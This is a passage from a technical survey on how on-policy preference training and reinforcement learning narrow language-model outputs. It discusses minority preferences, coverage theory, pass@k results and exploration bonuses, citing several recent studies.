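| A | 0 | 8 | 2.7 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| C | −4 | 4 | −1.3 |

B beats A in 59% of direct comparisons, because each vote counts the same however strongly the rater feels. Comparisons with C give some indication of that strength. A beats C 98% of the time but B does so only 67% of the time, because the minority prefers even C to B.

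Suppose the reference model gives all three answers equally often and $\beta=0.1$. If each pair of answers appears equally often in the dataset, DPO makes A about 8 times as likely as B. If the dataset has no comparisons with C, DPO instead makes B about 34 times as likely as A. On-policy sampling would cause this change by itself, because the policy soon almost stops giving C. The minority then loses its preferred answer, A, because C, which hardly anyone wanted, has disappeared from the comparisons.

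On-policy emphasis can also favor the group with the strongest preference. In Shirali and colleagues' example, removing the third answer moves DPO toward the answer with the higher average reward. The outcome of on-policy emphasis depends on what the model generates during training.

Survey data can show the same sensitivity. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. When all four options were equally common as alternatives, the Borda count ranked the third option first, although each group ranked it second or third. The fourth option, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. A moderate change in how common the alternatives were changed the Borda winner.

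A developer cannot learn the average reward from anonymous labels, no matter how many they collect. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each label with another from the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO, but a full solution needs more information about the raters.

### Answers that raters never see

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. In the 60/40 example, half of all pairs sampled from the reference model contain one A and one B. After training at $\beta=0.1$, only 3.4% of pairs do, so a developer who collects new labels on the model's own answers learns much less about how people compare the two. If opinion later shifted toward B, the developer would be slow to detect it from the new labels. Once B stops appearing at all, the developer can't infer from the absence of votes for B how many people want it.

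*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes the first kind, a preference dataset cannot record that anyone prefers it.

Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose the best of four responses. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B. The other three usually represented the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. One scale ran from traditional values, which emphasize religion and family, to secular-rational values. Another ran from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression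 values.

People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the values in their answers. In English, nearly all answers leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. The models' range covered only 41% of the human scores. Sampling at a higher temperature did not reliably widen the range of values, though in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

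The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. It comes from an analysis that excluded every choice of the default Llama answer, which participants chose from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default often gave participants a second option at the same end of the scale. When they included these choices, preferences shifted toward self-expression, but many people in every country still preferred answers expressing survival values, and preferences between traditional and secular-rational values remained balanced.

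On average across models, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples included at least one traditional answer, which is the rate expected if each sample had about a 4% chance of being traditional. The researchers then asked each model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming the values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models could therefore write such answers but rarely did so by default.

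Zhang and colleagues also tested whether varied candidates help a model learn different preferences. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and had GPT-4o choose the response that best expressed a given value. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that Llama-3.3-70B expressed that value better after supervised fine-tuning and DPO than before. A score of 50% means no change.

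| Value to learn | Four ordinary samples from the same model | Samples from 21 models | Four deliberately varied samples from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The first column uses the model's own ordinary answers, which are on-policy when training starts, and the model learned little from them. Answers from 21 models, which are mostly off-policy, were hardly better. Outside responses do not help much if the models that wrote them answer in similar ways. The third set worked best even though it came from the same model as the first, so the variety of the candidates mattered more than which model wrote them.

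GRPO gave broadly similar results, but that comparison is less controlled. Some runs with ordinary candidates used a KL penalty up to eight times as strong as the matching run with varied candidates, because the models tended to collapse under a weaker penalty, often into refusing to answer.

These experiments show that ordinary samples can be too uniform for training to learn some preferences, but they do not show that on-policy training caused the uniformity, because they used finished models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for using varied candidates covers only two scales of values. They used the approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, with 66% of the comparisons in languages other than English.

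Varied candidates can reveal minority preferences, but they do not change how training combines raters' choices. Suppose 60% of raters chose a secular reply to the grieving user and 40% chose a religious one. If the reference model gave both replies equally often, a model trained with DPO at $\beta=0.1$ would still give the secular reply about 98% of the time.

### When varied answers serve people badly

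A model that samples answers in proportion to public opinion may satisfy fewer people than one that always follows the majority. Suppose each user asks once and wants the answer they prefer. If the model always gives A, 60% of users get what they want. If it gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the share is

$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$$

Proportional sampling spreads the failures more evenly, because members of the minority get their preferred answer 40% of the time instead of never. But by chance, many people also get an answer they dislike, with no indication that another exists. For someone who wants to understand a dispute, one answer that explains both positions is probably better than a random draw from the two.

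Some minority answers are also worse. If 20% of raters choose a wrong answer to a factual question, a model that matches the distribution of their choices would be wrong 20% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore intend their method only for prompts with no single correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a distributionally pluralistic model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. They add that random variation is undesirable where developers need tight control over a model's behavior, as in customer support. Overton pluralism risks false balance, in which a model presents a poorly supported view as an equal alternative.

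Personalization may serve a minority better than varied sampling. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* treats it as a form of steerable pluralism. If each user's preference were known, the model could give everyone in the 60/40 example their preferred answer every time. However, people can still dispute which perspectives are acceptable, and Sorensen and colleagues note that steering by broad group labels can stereotype people. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

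Personalization still depends on varied candidates when developers collect preferences. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer Llama-3.3-70B without training by putting ten examples of a user's preferred answers in the prompt. The model's answers reflected self-expression values better than its default answers in 58% of comparisons when the examples came from ordinary samples, and in 86% when they came from deliberately varied samples. For traditional values the gain was much smaller, from 51% to 59%, so ten examples may not be enough to move a model far from its default answers.

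## Whether narrowing stops training from finding better behaviour

A policy that mostly samples the answers it already favors may never generate a better one, and training cannot directly reward an answer that never appears. This would be a form of premature convergence. There is also a strong argument that on-policy training helps find better answers, because improving the policy also improves the samples used in the next round. Which effect dominates depends on how rare the better answer is at the start and why it is rare.

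### A better answer that rarely appears

Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and training samples eight answers to that prompt at each of 1,000 steps. If the probability doesn't change, the best answer appears 0.8 times on average. The chance that it never appears is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{8{,}000}\approx e^{-0.8}\approx 0.45$$

Real training spreads its samples over many prompts. A prompt that comes up 20 times gets 160 samples, which have a 1.6% chance of including the best answer. Narrowing can lower that chance further. If training on common answers first cuts the best answer's probability to 1 in 100,000, the average number of times it appears in 1,000 steps falls to 0.08.

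Sampling the best answer once also changes little. Suppose it earns a reward of 1, and the other seven samples are all the same common answer and earn 0. One GRPO step of size 1 on a table of logits then raises the best answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 8,000.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many times a better behaviour must appear for training to reinforce it. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool works, so after two failures with the key, switching tools is the better choice. By varying how often the training games showed a switch, they controlled how rare switching was before they applied GRPO.

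The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won, computed from the starting model. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80. When the switch made up 1 in 232 or fewer of the decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. GRPO removed a quarter to a half of the switch's already small probability, because the key kept earning rewards. At the 1 in 232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when given four or eight times the training budget.

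The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. If the same threshold applied to the 1 in 10,000 answer, reaching even odds would take about 44,000 steps instead of 1,000. However, the count includes all prompts. Successful runs usually learned a general habit of switching and used it on all nine kinds of puzzle. In one case, these included a kind on which the model had never tried the other tool during training. A rare idea that helps on many prompts therefore has far more chances than a rare answer to a single prompt.

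### How on-policy training can improve its own data

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case for on-policy data. It studies a form of online DPO that works in rounds. Each round samples pairs of responses from the latest policy, labels them and trains on them. The target is $\pi^*$, the best policy under a KL penalty, with the starting model as a fixed reference.

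Their central quantity is coverage, which measures how well a policy's samples reveal the differences between responses that matter under the target. A vector of features describes each response, and $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of those features under policy $\pi$. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the smallest number for which

$$\mathbb{V}(\pi^*)\preceq C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi)$$

In any direction, the features vary at most $C$ times as much under the target as under the sampling policy. A value of $C$ near 1 is good. $C$ never exceeds the largest ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$, which is 5,000 if the target gives an answer half the time and the sampling policy gives it 1 time in 10,000.

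Let $r_k$ be a bound on the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds. If each round uses $n$ pairs, then roughly

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{a\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the target, and $a$ collects the other factors. A more accurate policy has better coverage, so its samples are more informative and the next policy is more accurate still. This is the coverage improvement principle.

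Suppose $C(r)=e^{2r}$, the general upper bound that Kim and colleagues use, with $a/n=0.001$ and a starting distance of 4. Three rounds of on-policy training reduce the distance to about 1.7, then 0.18, then 0.04. Drawing the same total number of pairs from the starting model would reduce it only to about 1.0. In general, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs from the starting model. On-policy training takes about the larger of $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is the starting distance.

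The first round has to be large enough, though. With a tenth as many pairs, the same formula gives a distance of 5.5 after one round, which is worse than the starting distance, so it guarantees no improvement. Kim and colleagues note that both kinds of training need a first batch on the order of $C$, which is unavoidable when every sample comes from the starting model. The principle therefore doesn't solve the problem of the 1 in 10,000 answer. It describes how quickly training can proceed once the starting model's samples contain enough information.

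The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that training minimizes each round's loss exactly, and that a weighted sum of known features can turn the starting model into the target. It also assumes that the target policy varies in every feature direction. The target is therefore diverse by assumption, and on-policy training converges to it without narrowing further. Kim and colleagues warn that this fails if each round uses the latest policy as its reference, because the rewards then compound until one answer remains.

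In a summarization experiment with Pythia-1.4B, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO that reused the first round's pairs leveled off and then got worse after one pass. On general chat, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%, while three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%. These comparisons don't separate the effect of on-policy data from the effect of new data, because only the on-policy runs received new responses after the first round. A fairer baseline would draw new pairs from the starting model each round.

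The fastest method in the theory is only partly on-policy. It takes half its samples from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, calculated in advance to cover all the feature directions. With this mixture, two rounds are enough, and the required number of pairs no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. The fixed half keeps adding variety from outside the current policy. Kim and colleagues did not include this sampler in their main experiments, and it would be hard to build for a language model, which has no short list of known features and possible responses.

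### When outside data work better

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report results that seem to contradict the case for on-policy data. They gave each model two rounds of DPO and tried every order of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, and the same preference model labeled both kinds. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent.

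| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

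Llama did better with on-policy data throughout, Phi-2 did better with off-policy data, and Zephyr did best with off-policy data followed by on-policy data. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model benefits most from diverse data in the first stage of training, which they call preference injection, and from high-quality data in the second, which they call preference fine-tuning.

They tested this explanation on Zephyr with a third dataset, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse. In the first round, training on Llama's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, while training on UltraFeedback raised it by 12.7. After a round on UltraFeedback, the order reversed, with Llama's responses adding 8.6 points and UltraFeedback adding 3.0. The Llama data was off-policy for Zephyr, so on-policy data cannot explain the reversal. But the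 two datasets could differ in many ways besides diversity and quality, and the experiment used only one model.

To find which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues have a preference model compare two of its responses to each prompt with two off-policy ones, in all four pairings. If the off-policy responses win more often, the model is in the first stage. The starting models' own responses won 62% of pairings for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper defines its score as the off-policy share of wins, but its numbers and rule make sense only if the score is the on-policy share.) Across these models and two others, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better data source in 14 of 15 comparisons using DPO. The exception was Zephyr after a round of on-policy data. Its responses won 58% of pairings, but it still gained more from off-policy data.

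This test measures whose answers are better, not how diverse they are. A simpler reading of the results is that a model should learn from other models as long as their answers are better than its own. That would also fit the earlier WPO experiments, in which on-policy data helped Llama 3 more than Mistral.

The two studies are compatible. Kim and colleagues' result for offline training concerns pairs sampled from the starting model, and they note that data from another source has its own coverage. When a weak model rarely writes good answers, its samples have poor coverage, and responses from stronger models can have much better coverage. After one round of training on such responses, Zephyr's own samples were good enough for on-policy training to make fast progress. In both studies, on-policy data worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already wrote good answers often.

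### Whether reinforcement learning solves new problems

The most direct evidence on whether narrowing stops training from finding better behaviour comes from tasks with checkable answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

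Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones. On the AIME24 competition problems, the starting model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. The trained model's written reasoning was also quite predictable under the starting model, although they checked this on only two problems. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because 24 of 25 very hard grade-school problems that the starting model answered correctly had at least one valid chain of reasoning. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every number of attempts.

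A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Some of the apparent gains must be luck, since a problem with a 1 in 256 chance of success per attempt has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. Increasing training from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered average pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

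Their explanation is overtraining on problems the model can already solve. One success in eight samples suggests a success rate near 12.5%, at which pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight samples, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. Every sampled answer to those problems was wrong, so the training consisted entirely of making the model's own wrong answers less likely.

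They used this to build a method that mostly skips problems with at least one observed success. It kept pass@256 at or above the starting model's on all four benchmarks, although its pass@1 was often slightly lower than with ordinary training. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, is three problems out of thirty.

Results from November 2026 are still mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model trained to write formal program specifications solved more problems after reinforcement learning than before it at every number of attempts. At 256 attempts it solved 96.3% of problems, up from 85.7%, and 33 problems were solvable only after training and one only before. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation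 for such mixed results. In its account, learning hard problems extends what a model can solve but causes forgetting on easier ones, which hides the gain mainly in subjects on which the model has trained heavily.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the clearest demonstration that training can find new solutions. They pretrained a model on single steps of a symbol-rewriting game, then used GRPO to teach it to reduce a long string to one symbol. On hard problems, the step-by-step solution was too long for the model's 256-token limit. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, it reliably solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts by combining several steps into one valid shortcut. When the model was instead fine-tuned on its own successful attempts,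 it improved faster at first but then leveled off, because it also learned invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in those attempts.

They found the same effect in Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Across four levels of difficulty, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any of them within 1,024. All of this training was on-policy. However, shortcuts emerged reliably only if the pretraining data had contained chains of simplifying steps.

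On-policy training can reach such solutions because a long answer may be rare even if it contains no unusual idea. A 20-step answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 if each step has a probability of 63%. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the probability of the whole answer rises to 12%, and it appears in about two-thirds of groups of eight sampled answers. In this case, narrowing at each step makes a new solution accessible. But if the answer is rare because it begins with an idea that the model tries 1 time in 10,000, practice on the remaining steps hardly helps, and reinforcing other openings makes the idea rarer.

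Ordinary sampling may not be enough for the second kind of rarity. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), reinforcement learning rarely led to correct answers on physics problems of a type that the starting model had never solved in 64 attempts. Neither more training nor a different reward changed that. Performance rose by 33 points when the model was shown the right formula and then trained on the solutions it wrote, with the formula removed from the prompt. The model wrote these solutions itself, but it would almost never have produced them from the question alone.

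### Exploration bonuses

A developer can also reward unlikely answers directly. Differential smoothing, from Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, does this only for correct ones. It changes GRPO's advantage $A(y)$ to

$$A_{\mathrm{DS}}(y)=\begin{cases}A(y)-\gamma_p\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\[2pt] A(y)+\gamma_n\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

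where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the sample, and $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_n$ are small positive constants. Log-probabilities are negative, so an unlikely correct answer gets a larger bonus and an unlikely wrong answer a larger penalty. An ordinary entropy bonus would protect unlikely mistakes as well. As written, the formula also favors long correct answers, because a longer response usually has a lower total probability.

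Gai and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to two biases. First, training is more likely to sample, and so to reinforce, correct answers that are already common. Second, a correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. Proportional gains leave the ratios between correct answers unchanged, so only the first bias can narrow their range.

On mathematics benchmarks, differential smoothing outperformed GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points on pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points on pass@64. The table shows a further comparison with the starting model, in percentage points.

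| Attempts | GRPO minus starting model | Differential smoothing minus starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 4,096 | −2.6 | +1.9 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

In this test, ordinary GRPO outperformed the starting model until somewhere between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts. For a user making a hundred attempts, GRPO would still have been much better than no training. Differential smoothing stayed ahead of the starting model throughout, though it did slightly worse than GRPO between 16 and 128 attempts.

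*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds an exploration bonus to online DPO. Besides the usual loss on labeled pairs, it penalizes the probability of responses $\tilde y$ sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss constrains the ratios between responses that labelers have compared, but not how much probability goes to responses outside the data. The second term, which has a positive weight $\alpha$, shifts probability toward those responses. The policy then samples more of them, and labelers judge whether they are good.

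Gradient steps may not deliver much of this benefit. When the policy is a table of logits and still equals the reference model, the second term has no average effect, just as penalizing a policy's own samples regardless of quality had none in the earlier calculation. With Llama-3-8B, the bonus improved chat benchmark scores over the same procedure with $\alpha=0$, and the resulting model was comparable to one that used four times as much data. Higher scores alone don't show that the gain came from discovering unusual answers.

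### Deceptive problems

A problem is deceptive when following the score leads a search away from the best solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The ordinary score was how close the robot finished to the exit. In their harder maze, dead ends ran close to the exit, while the real route first led away from it. Evolution using this score solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs.

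Novelty search scored each robot by the average distance between its end point and the nearest end points of other robots, current or archived, and ignored the distance to the exit. Once robots had filled a dead end, stopping there scored low, so the search spread through the rest of the maze. It found the exit in 39 of 40 runs. But when the researchers removed part of the outer wall, robots could score well by wandering off in endless new directions, and the search rarely found the exit. Text resembles the open maze because there are unlimited new ways to write nonsense. That is a reason to combine novelty with a quality threshold, as several of the rarity rewards for language models do.

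Preference data is deceptive only when the policy must pass through worse answers to reach better ones. A rare best answer does not meet this condition if raters score it highest, because reinforcing it is correct whenever it appears. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, a familiar one that succeeds 70% of the time and an unfamiliar one that succeeds 20% of the time but would reach 95% with long practice. If the success rates stay fixed at first, the unfamiliar method's share falls from 50% to 0.7% in ten units of time under the replicator equation. The model then almost stops using the unfamiliar method before it has had enough practice to reach 95%.

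Human raters could create the same trap by preferring a polished, conventional essay to a clumsy attempt at a more original one. Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics run had a similar problem, since early rewards for short answers led the model to write ever shorter ones. By contrast, the symbol-rewriting game was not deceptive, because the easy problems rewarded the steps that the shortcuts later combined.

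Narrowing can be useful exploitation where the score is reliable, as when a policy drops its wrong answers to an arithmetic question. Gai and colleagues found that the value of extra variety depended on how many correct solutions a problem had. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5 solutions, and by 6.0% on mathematics problems, which averaged 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 3.4% on the number game Countdown, which averaged 15.7. Nobody can count the good answers to a request for a story or for advice, but there are surely far more of them than for a logic puzzle, so narrowing probably does more harm there.
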